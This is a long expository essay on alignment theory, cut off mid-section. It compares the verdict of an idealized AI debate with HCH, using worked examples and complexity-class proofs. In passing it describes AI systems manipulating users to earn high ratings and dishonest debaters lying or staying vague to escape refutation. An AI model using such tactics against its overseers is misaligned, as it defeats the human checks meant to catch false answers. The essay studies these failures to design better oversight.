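# The verdict of an ideal AI debate compared with the answer of HCH

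## The two idealized answers and how each is defined

Debate and HCH are two thought experiments from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Both are attempts to define the right answer to a question too hard for any person to check. Debate defines it as the answer a human judge endorses after two AI systems have argued about it as well as possible. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", defines it as the answer of a person who can delegate parts of the question to copies of themselves, who can delegate in the same way, and so on without end. The researcher Paul Christiano helped develop both, and people who discuss them often assume they give the same answer.

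Such a definition is needed because training an AI system requires a signal that tells good answers from bad ones. In the board game Go, the rules supply this signal. For some other tasks, a person can show how to do the task or, if they can't, rate the result. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot's backflip, which a person may be unable to control but can easily recognise. For tasks that *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, a person can do neither. A trainer could wait years to see whether the economy grows, but the system would then learn very slowly. A trainer could instead use a quicker measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but the system may then learn to manipulate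 users into giving high ratings.

An arithmetic problem has a correct answer whether or not anyone can find it. A question about economic policy mixes facts with value judgements, so it is much less clear what would make an answer correct. Ideal debate and HCH both use a human's judgement as the standard and idealize the help that the human gets.

### Debate and its verdict

The basic game, as Irving and colleagues set it out, runs like this:

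1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by as much.

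The running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice opens with Alaska and Bob with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. This goes on until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's confidence doesn't end the game, since the judge may have felt certain about Bali after the opening answers only by overlooking the passport. A debater also can't switch answers. If Alice had replied to Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she should lose, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate is played out this way during training. Once the debaters are trained, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

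To get a precise verdict out of the game, write q for the question, x₀ for Alice's opening (her answer included), x₁ for Bob's opening, x₂ for Alice's next statement, and so on. Let J(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) be 1 if the judge picks Alice after reading all that, and 0 if the judge picks Bob. Alice wants J high and Bob wants it low, so the value of the game is

V(q) = max over x₀, min over x₁, max over x₂, … of J(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

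We evaluate this expression from the end. For every exchange that lacks only its last statement, we find the last statement that serves its speaker best. Given those choices, we find the best next-to-last statement, and so on back to the opening. If V(q) is 1, Alice has an opening from which she can win whatever Bob says, and the answer in that opening is debate's verdict. Irving and colleagues write this condition with logical quantifiers: there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, for which the judge says yes.

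The formula defines the verdict by J's judgment, without reference to truth, so a different judge may give a different verdict. A claim about judges, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", is supposed to tie the verdict to the truth. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as an empirical matter that could hold for some questions and fail for others. The formula may also give more than one winning answer, or none. If two resorts are equally defensible, both openings win. No opening wins if Bob speaks last and the judge always sides with the last speaker. Irving and colleagues recognise this last kind of failure and note that experimenters can measure it by asking the judge for an opinion at several stages and seeing whether it settles.

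Optimal play is also a strong assumption, because the max and the min range over every statement that anyone could make. With a thousand possible statements per turn and ten turns, there are 10³⁰ possible debates, and the judge reads only one. The reason for the answer lies in the whole tree of points and counterpoints. The hope is that one path, chosen by two players who know the rest of the tree, is good evidence about the whole, much as an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play a game.

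### HCH

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post he first published in January 2016, asks the reader to imagine a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would answer if Hugh had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on down. If H(q, M) stands for what the human answers to question q with access to a machine M, the definition is

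HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

HCH is a fixed point in the sense that if the machine a human consults is HCH, the human's answers are the same as the machine's. Christiano considered this the best way he had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

One problem is that the equation is circular and may have many solutions. If Hugh passes on every question unaltered, no Hugh ever does any work, and any answer satisfies the equation. A commenter on the post, cousin_it, raised a nastier case, in which an answer brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer and so also satisfies the equation. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition unless the chains of questions end, and said he wouldn't count on a method finding the good solution by magic. The usual fix is to require that each question be smaller, in some sense, than the one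 it came from, so that every branch stops at a person who can answer without help. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to break up reasoning tasks, includes a stopping point from the start. It begins with a procedure that may call on a human worker at most n times, with 15 minutes for each worker, and HCH is what the procedure becomes when n has no bound.

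HCH also varies with which human is copied and how long each copy has to work. The clock has to stop while a copy waits for its sub-answers, because otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the time given to the person at the top. Christiano was asked what a modest version could do with one day per person, ten questions each and ten levels. He guessed that it was in the region of getting from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or some three million years of work, so the guess is perhaps more plausible than it sounds. It is doubtful whether one-day pieces of work can add up to such a result, since nobody in the tree ever has more than a day to learn anything. The hope that hard questions can be broken into steps small enough for one person is called factored cognition.

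Nobody in HCH is anybody's opponent. Each copy tries to return whatever is most useful to the copy that asked.

### One multiplication, done both ways

Take the question "What is 987 × 123?" and suppose a person can add a few numbers and compute products like 80 × 20, but can't do anything harder in one step.

In HCH, the person at the top splits 987 × 123 into parts and asks three copies for 987 × 100, 987 × 20 and 987 × 3. Each copy splits its part again. The copy with 987 × 20 asks for 900 × 20, 80 × 20 and 7 × 20, gets back 18,000, 1,600 and 140, and reports 19,740. The other two report 98,700 and 2,961. The person at the top adds the three results and answers 121,401. This answer depends on the work of all thirteen people, with one at the top, three in the middle and nine at the bottom.

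In the debate, suppose Alice opens with a wrong answer, 121,301, and Bob with the correct answer, 121,401. Alice has to support her answer with parts that add up to it, so at least one part must be false. She offers 98,700 for 987 × 100, 19,640 for 987 × 20, and 2,961 for 987 × 3. Bob challenges 19,640. Alice must defend it, again with parts that add up, and offers 18,000, 1,500 and 140. Bob challenges 80 × 20 = 1,500. The judge can calculate that product, sees that it should be 1,600, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had opened with 121,401, she could have stated every part truthfully, and Bob would have had no false part to challenge. So 121,401 is the only opening that wins, and debate's verdict is the same as HCH's answer.

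The judge in this debate checked two additions and one product. Only seven of the thirteen products came up, and for four of those (987 × 100, 987 × 3, 900 × 20 and 7 × 20) the judge accepted Alice's figure without checking it. This was safe because Bob chose the branch with the error. If he had chosen 987 × 3 instead, Alice could have defended it truthfully to the end and won with a wrong answer. In HCH, no one has to find the bad branch, because people work through all the branches. But if the person given 80 × 20 mistakenly answers 1,500, the error carries through to the final answer, and no one is looking for it.

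In HCH, a person has to work out how to split the problem, while in the debate Alice supplies the split. This difference doesn't matter in the multiplication example, because anyone who learned long multiplication knows how to do it.

### Weak HCH, strong HCH and amplification

The definition of HCH leaves open what the copies may send each other. In weak HCH they exchange ordinary text short enough for one person to read, so a person can't receive the task of sorting a list with a million entries, let alone divide it among other copies.

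Strong HCH removes the limit with pointers, which are labels that stand for something without showing it. A copy might get the question "What is [1] × [2]?", where each label stands for a number a million digits long. The copy can open a label to see a little of its contents, or pass it unopened to another copy. In Ought's example of a book, the reader sees the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. The objects behind the pointers can be any size and contain more pointers, but no one person ever sees more than about a page. Debate handles large questions in a somewhat similar way, by letting the debaters reveal small pieces of the material to the judge, provided that a revealed piece can't be a lie.

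Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, describes strong HCH broadly, with copies that talk to one another directly and share an external memory. He adds that most people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano himself had come to mean the strong one. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, gives a narrower definition that requires only the pointers. The complexity results for strong HCH use this definition, and it is the useful one for comparing strong HCH with debate.

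Nobody can run either version, because each needs an endless supply of copies. Amplification is a training method for approximating HCH. Christiano and colleagues start with a person H and an untrained model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for the team of H and several copies of X. In each round of training, H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions one at a time, reads each reply, and then writes a final answer. X learns to predict that answer from the question alone. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate H and takes H's place in most rounds.

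At first X gives random replies, so the team does no better than H alone, and X learns the answers H can give without help. In the multiplication example, those are products like 80 × 20. H can then use X's answers to such products to work out 987 × 20, and X learns that answer too. After that, the team can work out 987 × 123. The team stays a little ahead of X as X learns from it. If X ever caught up completely, its answer to every question would equal the team's answer, which is the HCH equation with X in place of HCH. Hubinger uses this fact in his proofs, that a perfectly trained model computes the fixed point.

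Real training stops short of that ideal. Christiano distinguishes a predictor's forecast of what HCH would say from the result of training the predictor on a human who consults that same predictor. The second is easier to build but will generally make worse predictions. The trained model also needn't think in the shape of a tree. Christiano and colleagues treat the splitting into subquestions as scaffolding that disappears after training. Zhu adds that each node in the tree is better pictured as a cautious AI assistant than as an unaided human. This is why HCH, as a standard of correctness, is the answer of an assisted human.

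### The complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how fast the effort of solving them grows with the length of the question. Irving and colleagues introduced it to the study of debate by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Six classes come up repeatedly, and strictly speaking they contain only yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the fourth digit of 987 × 123 a 4?"

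P contains the problems, such as multiplication, that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by itself. NP contains the problems where such an algorithm can check a "yes" answer when given a short hint. One example is whether 121,401 has a divisor between 45 and 50. Finding a divisor takes some trying, but dividing by the hint 47 confirms that the answer is yes.

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves, because a program can try every line of play and reuse the same memory each time.

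EXP allows exponential time. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), uses a definition in which a problem is in EXP if some Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape) halts with the answer within 2 to the power of a polynomial in the question's length, counted in steps. The memory may grow exponentially too. NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P. A computer can check a "yes" in exponential time if it gets a hint, which may be exponentially long, far too long for any person to read. A problem is decidable if some Turing machine always halts with the right answer, with no bound on time or memory. Some problems are undecidable, and the best known is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

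Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ decidable

The first and fourth inclusions hold because an algorithm that can solve a problem can ignore the hint. The second holds because a computer with polynomial memory can try every short hint in turn. The third holds because such a computer has only exponentially many possible states, so if it halts, it does so within exponential time.

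Standard theorems show that P is smaller than EXP, that NP is smaller than NEXP, and that NEXP is smaller than the class of decidable problems. At least one of the inclusions between P and EXP must therefore be strict, meaning that the larger class contains more problems, but textbooks list each individual step from P to NEXP as an open problem. The most famous one, P against NP, was still open in late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that the two differ at 96 percent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it by a point when both companies proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Four days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still treated a solution as hypothetical.

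Hubinger assigns a complexity class to an alignment method by asking whether, for every problem in the class, a human working in polynomial time could follow some strategy under which any optimal model answers correctly. He states that the human need not be able to verify the answer, as long as it is correct whenever the model is optimal.

### Three questions

With both answers defined, there are three things to settle.

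1. Do the two answers coincide? They do for 987 × 123. Irving and colleagues expected the two methods to have similar power in theory, since long adversarial games and deep recursion both define PSPACE. But similar power is a statement about which problems some suitable judge or human could solve, and it leaves open whether debate and HCH, built around the same actual person, agree on a given question.

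2. When does an opponent who picks what the judge sees make the answer better, and when worse? Bob's freedom to choose the branch exposed the false product. The same freedom would let a dishonest Bob steer the judge towards whatever part of a true argument is hardest to follow. HCH has no such opponent, for good and ill.

3. What do the complexity classes imply? Hubinger's list of July 2020 puts debate at PSPACE, weak HCH at EXP, debate with cross-examination (one debater may question copies of the other) at NEXP, and strong HCH at everything decidable. It looks like a ranking. But no one has proved that PSPACE and NEXP are different, and every entry assumes optimal models and a human who never slips.

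## Proofs that ideal debate and deep recursion solve the same problems

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they argue that the two are approximately equivalent. Their argument uses two descriptions of PSPACE. It is the class of problems that can be reduced to deciding who wins a game of polynomial length, and also the class that a recursive procedure of polynomial depth can solve. A debate is such a game, and HCH is a recursive procedure whose depth is the number of levels in the tree of people.

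The limit on depth matters. Without it, weak HCH reaches EXP, which is why Hubinger's list puts it above debate.

### One formula, evaluated both ways

The standard example of a PSPACE problem is deciding whether a quantified formula is true. *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness* (Bun, 2023) gives the example "there is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes '(x or y) and z' true", where each letter is either true or false.

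We can treat the formula as a debate in which Alice argues that it is true and Bob argues that it is false. Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, Alice chooses z, and the judge evaluates "(x or y) and z". Alice can always win by choosing x = true, which makes "x or y" true whatever Bob chooses, and then z = true, so the formula is true. The condition for debate's verdict has the same pattern of "there is" and "for every", except that the debaters choose statements instead of true or false.

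We can also give the formula to a tree of people. The person at the top asks one copy what happens if x is true and another what happens if x is false. Those two ask four copies about y, and the four ask eight copies about z. The eight at the bottom have values for all three letters, so they just evaluate the formula. A person handling "there is" reports true if either reply is true, and a person handling "for every" reports true only if both are. The branch with x = false fails, because y might be false too. The branch with x = true succeeds, so the person at the top reports that the formula is true.

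The tree used fifteen people and tried all eight combinations. The judge in the debate looked at one.

### Why this covers all of PSPACE

Deciding these formulas is PSPACE-complete, which means that the problem is in PSPACE and that every other problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time translation into it. A method that decides all such formulas can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

The translation works by repeated halving. If a computer's entire state fits in 100 bits, a run that halts can take up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. Suppose Alice claims that such a computer halts with the answer "yes". No judge could follow the whole run, so Alice describes the computer's state at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice then describes the state halfway through that half, and Bob picks again. After 100 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can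 check.

If the answer is "yes", Alice can describe the true states and Bob will never find a false half. If it isn't, at least one of the two halves is false whatever state Alice describes, and Bob can pick it. Bun presents this as a two-player game and then writes it as a quantified formula.

It remains to show that neither method goes beyond PSPACE. A computer can find the winner of a debate by depth-first evaluation. It follows one line of statements to the end and applies the judge's rule, then goes back one statement and tries the next possibility, keeping only the best result so far at each turn. It can reuse the same memory for each line because, as Ladha (2024) writes in *In and around PSPACE*, "After an algorithm finishes running, you get the space back." Even for a ten-turn debate with 10³⁰ possible endings, the computer only has to remember ten statements and ten results at any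 time. The search takes impractically long, but PSPACE puts no limit on time.

Depth-first evaluation also works for a tree of people. Ladha's rule is that the memory needed equals the depth of the recursion multiplied by the memory used at each level. For Christiano's ten-level version of HCH, a computer that imitated the billion or so people one at a time would need to store only ten people's notes at once. If the number of levels and the length of the notes are both polynomial, the memory needed is polynomial too.

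The judge in a debate needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of the judge's calculation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. If the calculation has 1,024 steps, the judge reads 13 bits: ten to find the step Bob is pointing to, and three for its two inputs and its result. The paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only as the logarithm of the question's length. It estimates around 20 bits for a million-bit question, but that is closer to a minimum, because the number also depends on how long the judge's calculation is. With a trillion steps, the same method takes 43 bits. That is still far less reading than HCH requires, since someone in the tree has to read every part of the question that affects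 the answer.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to some large number. In a small case, there are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, Bob picks a half, and they repeat this until one number is left.

| Range | Alice's claim | Her figures for the two halves | Bob picks |
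|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge did four additions and tested one number. If Alice had answered six, she could have given true figures at every step.

In HCH, the person at the top asks one copy to count the primes from 0 to 7 and another to count those from 8 to 15. The copies split their ranges in the same way, until sixteen people at the bottom each test one number. The other fifteen people, including the one at the top, each add the two counts they get back. The 31 people find six primes in total.

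For the primes below 2²⁰⁰, the debate needs 200 rounds of halving. The tree is also about 200 levels deep, but it needs about 3 × 10⁶⁰ people. The fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues mention would need roughly 10³⁰ steps. Both methods stay within PSPACE because the number of rounds and levels grows with the number of digits, while the number of primes grows exponentially.

### Which part of one method does the job of which part of the other

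To compare the two methods as ways of training AI, Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three parts. The Questioner breaks a question into subquestions, the Answerer answers them, and the Checker combines the replies into an answer to the original question. In the prime example, the Questioner splits the range, the Answerer supplies the two counts, and the Checker adds them.

Alice corresponds to the Answerer and the judge to the Checker. Bob corresponds to the Questioner because he decides what Alice has to answer next. The Questioner learns by imitating the subquestions that humans ask, whereas Bob learns by trying to win, so he looks for the question that Alice will find hardest to answer if she is wrong.

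Irving and colleagues suggest removing this difference by training the Questioner adversarially to help the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies. The Questioner would then do Bob's job and could learn to ask questions no human would have thought of. Amplification would gain the benefits of self-play, in which each side improves because its opponent does. One could also move debate towards amplification by training the debaters on human-written statements.

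"AI safety via debate" calls the equivalence between debate and amplification "far from exact". Debaters get feedback on the whole game, while amplification gives feedback at each step. Debate as the paper describes it uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, while the simplest amplification uses supervised learning, in which it learns from examples. According to the paper, designers could adjust all these features in either direction.

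The subanswers also have different purposes. In amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answer comes from a debater with a position to defend. If someone asks an amplified model how many primes there are from 8 to 15, it should try to say two, whatever anyone has claimed about the full range. Alice, a debater who has already claimed that the full range contains seven, says three to keep her figures consistent.

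In an online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano said it was useful to have a debater choose the questions because training can cover only some of the subquestions in a large tree. An error deep in the tree might never come up in training, so the model would never learn to correct it. A debater who knows about the error can steer the debate towards it. Christiano said that in 2015 this had been his main argument for debate.

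### Choosing a holiday from 1,024 places

In the prime example, both methods need about the same depth. The holiday example shows that debate can be much shallower. Suppose there are 1,024 destinations and a person can compare only two at a time, but always consistently.

A tree can find the best of 1,024 destinations with a knockout tournament. The first round has 512 comparisons, the second has 256, and so on until one place is left, so the tree has ten levels. Each comparison eliminates one place, so there are 1,023 in total.

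In the debate, Alice names a place, Bob names a place, and the judge compares them. If Alice names anything except the best place, Bob can win by naming the best one. If she names the best, Bob can't improve on it, and we can let the judge decide ties in her favour. So Alice wins only by naming the best place. With a million destinations, the tree would need 20 levels, but the judge would still make only one comparison.

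Debate reduces the human's work, but the debaters still have to know which place is best. Ideal debaters are assumed to know this, while real ones would have to learn it.

Irving wrote in the same discussion that debate's advantage comes from the difficulty of asking the right subquestion. If the Answerer says "Alaska" but the best place is Bali, a single question, "Is Bali better than Alaska?", exposes the mistake. But a person who doesn't already suspect Bali has no reason to ask it, so they have to go through the whole tournament. An adversarially trained Questioner would ask it straight away, and debate would lose its advantage.

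None of this affects the complexity class, because the number of tournament levels grows only logarithmically with the number of places, so the tree's depth is still polynomial. Two methods can belong to the same class even if one requires a person to do a thousand times as much work as the other.

### Why equal classes don't guarantee equal answers

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" so that optimal play in the debate solves it. We choose the judge after the problem. If the problem is counting primes, we choose a judge who can add and test for primality, and if it is settling a game of Go, we choose one who knows the rules and can count the score. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any one judge can do both.

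The judge's rule determines the verdict of an ideal debate on every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that one can write the verdict directly from the rule by replacing each "there is" with a series of "or"s and each "for every" with a series of "and"s. HCH's answer depends instead on which subquestions the person asks and what they do with the replies. If we choose a judge who counts primes correctly and a person who delegates the counting correctly, the verdict and HCH's answer will agree because both are right. But an actual person already has a way of judging and a way of delegating, and the proofs give no reason why the two should lead to the same answer.

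The verdict of an ideal debate and HCH's answer can differ even if the person never makes a mistake. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simple game in which debaters can only reveal individual facts. The judge starts with the correct odds, updates them correctly, and will hear only a limited number of facts. Each debater loses more points the further their answer is from the judge's final estimate.

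Suppose the facts are the positions of 1,024 switches, each set by a coin flip, and the question is whether the number of switches that are on is odd. Each debater may reveal ten of them. Whichever twenty they reveal, the chance that the number is odd is still exactly 50 percent, because the other 1,004 are unknown. The best answer for both debaters is "50 percent", so that is debate's verdict.

A tree of people can find the exact answer in ten levels by asking whether the number is odd in each half and combining the replies. A debate can also find it with a different judge, who makes Alice state "odd" or "even" for each half and lets Bob choose which half to examine. The first judge refused to consider any claim about a large group of switches that they couldn't see for themselves. This wasn't an error, and it seems a reasonable habit in someone listening to a possible liar. Kovařík and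 Carey prove that their debate reaches the truth if each debater can reveal as many facts as the answer depends on, but here that would be 1,024 facts each.

Other differences arise when the person's judgements are inconsistent, for example when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This example doesn't come from the proofs.

- In the debate, Alice loses whatever she says first. Bob answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. No opening wins, so debate has no verdict.
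- In the tree, the result depends on the order of the comparisons. If the person compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C, so the answer is C. If they start with B and C, the answer is A. If they start with A and C, it is B. Whichever option sits out the first comparison wins.

The rules of the debate also matter. In Kovařík and Carey's version, the debaters choose their answers at the same time, which turns this case into rock-paper-scissors. The best strategy is to pick each option a third of the time, so the winning answer is random.

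The question may have no right answer, and then it seems unfair to blame a method for failing to find one. But people do have preferences like these, and the tree would still return an answer with no sign that anything was wrong. The debate at least shows that every answer has a successful challenger. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) excludes the problem by defining a judge as valid only if each question has exactly one answer that a debater can defend against every reply. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats it as an open problem. It warns that the current theorems about a newer form of debate give no guarantees for questions with no perfect answer, and that the debate could produce anything.

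The two methods can also give different answers when chance is involved. Irving and colleagues point out that the halving method works only for simulations without randomness. For example, someone might flip a coin 1,000 times, stepping right for heads and left for tails, and the question is where they are likely to end up. In a tree, each person at the bottom can flip one coin, and the total will be within about 62 steps of the start about 95 percent of the time. In a debate, Alice can claim that the walk ended 1,000 steps to the right. Bob can make her defend any part of it, but each part comes down to single flips that landed heads, and no single one of those is unusual. A judge who checks only the steps has to accept a result that had a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

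In this case Bob could point to the total and ask the judge how likely a thousand heads in a row would be. Irving and colleagues doubt that such a sign always exists. One can also put the random numbers into the question, which makes the simulation deterministic, so the theorem applies again. But Irving and colleagues think real AI systems probably couldn't learn the resulting debate, especially if the simulation is chaotic.

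### What kind of evidence the classes provide

Lechner and colleagues give another reason not to take the theorem as a description of future AI: the theorem guarantees that a winning strategy exists, but not that anyone can find it. They also argue that even a vastly superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP), let alone PSPACE-hard ones. They base this on the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, or a quantum version of one, can efficiently simulate any physical computer. They expect AI's advantage over people to come more from what it has learned about the world than from sheer computation. If they are right, whether a method helps a person check that learned knowledge matters more than which complexity class the method reaches.

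Irving and colleagues wrote that their complexity arguments "are analogies only", and that they didn't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their theoretical model gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that the judge, though limited, makes no errors. The analogy led them to hope that what an AI can learn to do would be limited by the models and our ability to train them, rather than by a person's ability to check answers.

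## Cross-examination, unlimited depth and pointers in the complexity proofs

Debate and recursion solve the same problems when both have polynomial depth. But HCH as Christiano defined it has no depth limit, and in July 2020 Evan Hubinger worked out what a tree of people could do without that limit. His post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* put weak HCH at PSPACE and strong HCH at every decidable problem. In the comments, a reader sketched a proof that weak HCH also reaches EXP. Hubinger replied that he was already preparing a proof, which he published six days after the original post.

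The class could rise so quickly because all of Hubinger's results are lower bounds. Each proof gives one strategy for the human, and a better one may exist, so each method is at least as powerful as the list shows and may be more powerful. To rank two methods, we would also need upper bounds on what each can do, which Hubinger didn't try to prove.

### One cell at a time

Hubinger's PSPACE proof uses a tree with no branches. Each question contains the complete state of a computer. The person who receives it carries out one step, writes down the new state, and asks a copy to continue from there. Whoever sees the computer stop reports the result, and the others pass it back up the line, which may be 2¹⁰⁰ people long. The only restriction is that the state has to fit into a question that one person can read, so the proof covers only polynomial memory.

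A computer that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps may fill too much memory for anyone to describe its whole state. In the proof for EXP, each question therefore concerns only one cell of the Turing machine's tape at one time step.

A very small machine can add one to the binary number 011. Its head sits on one cell. If the cell holds a 1, the machine changes it to 0 and moves the head left. If the cell holds a 0, the machine changes it to 1 and stops.

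| After step | Tape | Head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 1 | right cell |
| 1 | 0 1 0 | middle cell |
| 2 | 0 0 0 | left cell |
| 3 | 1 0 0 | stopped |

Suppose someone asks a person in the tree what the left cell holds after step 3. The person asks one copy what the cell held after step 2, and a second copy whether the head was on it then. The replies are "0" and "yes", so the answer is 1. The second copy asks whether the head was on the middle cell after step 1, and whether that cell held a 1. The questions go back one step at a time until they reach step 0, which the original question describes.

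The same method works for a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Nobody could read the tape, but a step number and a cell number can each be written in 31 digits, and the answer to any question still depends on the answers to a few questions about the step before.

Hubinger first used this strategy for another training method, market making, in which one model predicts what a human will conclude and a second model looks for arguments that change the prediction. So the strategy can reach EXP with or without an adversary.

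### Why weak HCH goes no further than EXP

A short argument gives an upper bound for weak HCH under three assumptions. The first is that the human is deterministic, so the same question with the same replies always gets the same answer. The second is that the recursion always ends. The third is that the length of every question and answer in the tree is at most polynomial in the length of the original question.

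If each person in the tree for the long computation asks only two subquestions and the questions go back 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the tree contains about 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ people. But if questions are at most 200 bits long, there are fewer than 2²⁰¹ different ones, so most of these people answer questions that others are answering too.

A computer can therefore work out HCH's answer with a table that has one line, initially blank, for each possible question. It goes through the table repeatedly, imitating the human on each question. If the human asks only subquestions whose answers are already in the table, the computer writes down the human's answer. Otherwise it leaves the line blank for now. Because the recursion ends, as long as any question that matters is still blank, there is a blank question whose subquestions have all been answered, so each pass fills at least one line. The number of passes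 is at most the number of lines. Both are exponential, and so is their product, so the calculation takes exponential time.

Together with Hubinger's lower bound, this places weak HCH at exactly EXP. The result depends on the human always giving the same answer to the same question, and on a limit to question length. If the human's answers varied, the table would have to hold probabilities, and rounding errors could build up over an exponentially long chain. If each copy could write a slightly longer question than the one it received, the questions could become enormously long after 2¹⁰⁰ levels, and the table would need more than exponentially many lines.

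### A longer debate also reaches EXP

Hubinger's list puts weak HCH above debate, but his HCH may be exponentially deep, while the debate has to finish in a polynomial number of rounds.

The class of problems a debate can solve also depends on its length. Irving and colleagues start with a judge who answers questions alone and can solve problems in P. If one debater makes one statement, the class becomes NP. If a second debater may reply, it becomes Σ₂P, and each further statement adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy. Debate reaches PSPACE only when the number of statements can grow with the size of the question.

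The next step is to allow exponentially many statements. No judge can read such a debate in full, but the judge may not need to. A chess player can tell whose king is in check by looking at the board, without remembering the earlier moves. Suppose the judge likewise keeps only a short note of the debate's current position and forgets how the debaters got there.

Alice might falsely claim that the small machine's left cell holds 0 after step 3. To support this, she says that the cell held 0 after step 2 and that the head was somewhere else. Bob disputes the claim about the head. Alice then says that after step 1 the head was on the middle cell, but that this cell held 0, so the machine stopped there. Bob disputes the 0. To defend it, Alice has to claim something about the start of the run that would have put a 0 in the middle cell. She loses because the judge can see the starting tape, 0 1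 1, with the head on the right. At every moment, the judge's note contained one claim about one cell at one step.

This is essentially a proof from 1981. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied Turing machines that alternate between "there is" and "for every", as two opposing players would. In their version, four symbols from one step determine each symbol of the next. One player guesses the four, the other picks which of them to check, and they continue back to the start. Such machines with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXP. To show that the machines can't solve more, Chandra and colleagues use the same idea as the table of questions for HCH: they list every possible position, mark each one as undecided, and update the marks until none changes.

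| | Polynomial depth | Exponential depth, short messages or positions |
|---|---|---|
| HCH | PSPACE | EXP |
| Debate | PSPACE | EXP |

The gap on Hubinger's list comes from the depth that each proof allows, and it disappears when both methods get the same depth. Training could avoid running either method to its full depth. Amplification can aim at a tree 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep because it trains on one question at a time and uses the model's own answers for the subquestions. A designer could shorten a debate of 2¹⁰⁰ rounds in the same way, by stopping after one exchange and asking a model to predict who would win the rest.

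If the debate has to stay short, other changes to its rules make little difference. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys several, such as replacing a player with coin flips, or having the referee flip a few coins and read only a constant number of bits of the game. The complexity class is PSPACE in each case, as long as both players see everything and the game has polynomial length. To get beyond PSPACE with a short debate, we need to change what the debaters can see.

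### Copies that can't compare notes

Cross-examination came out of experiments with human debaters, run by a team at OpenAI in late 2019, which found that dishonest debaters escaped by being vague. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a dishonest debater who claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She could say that there are three up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10" (5 and 7). She can then say that "between" includes 5 if her opponent attacks the second count, and that it excludes 5 if he attacks the way she divided the range.

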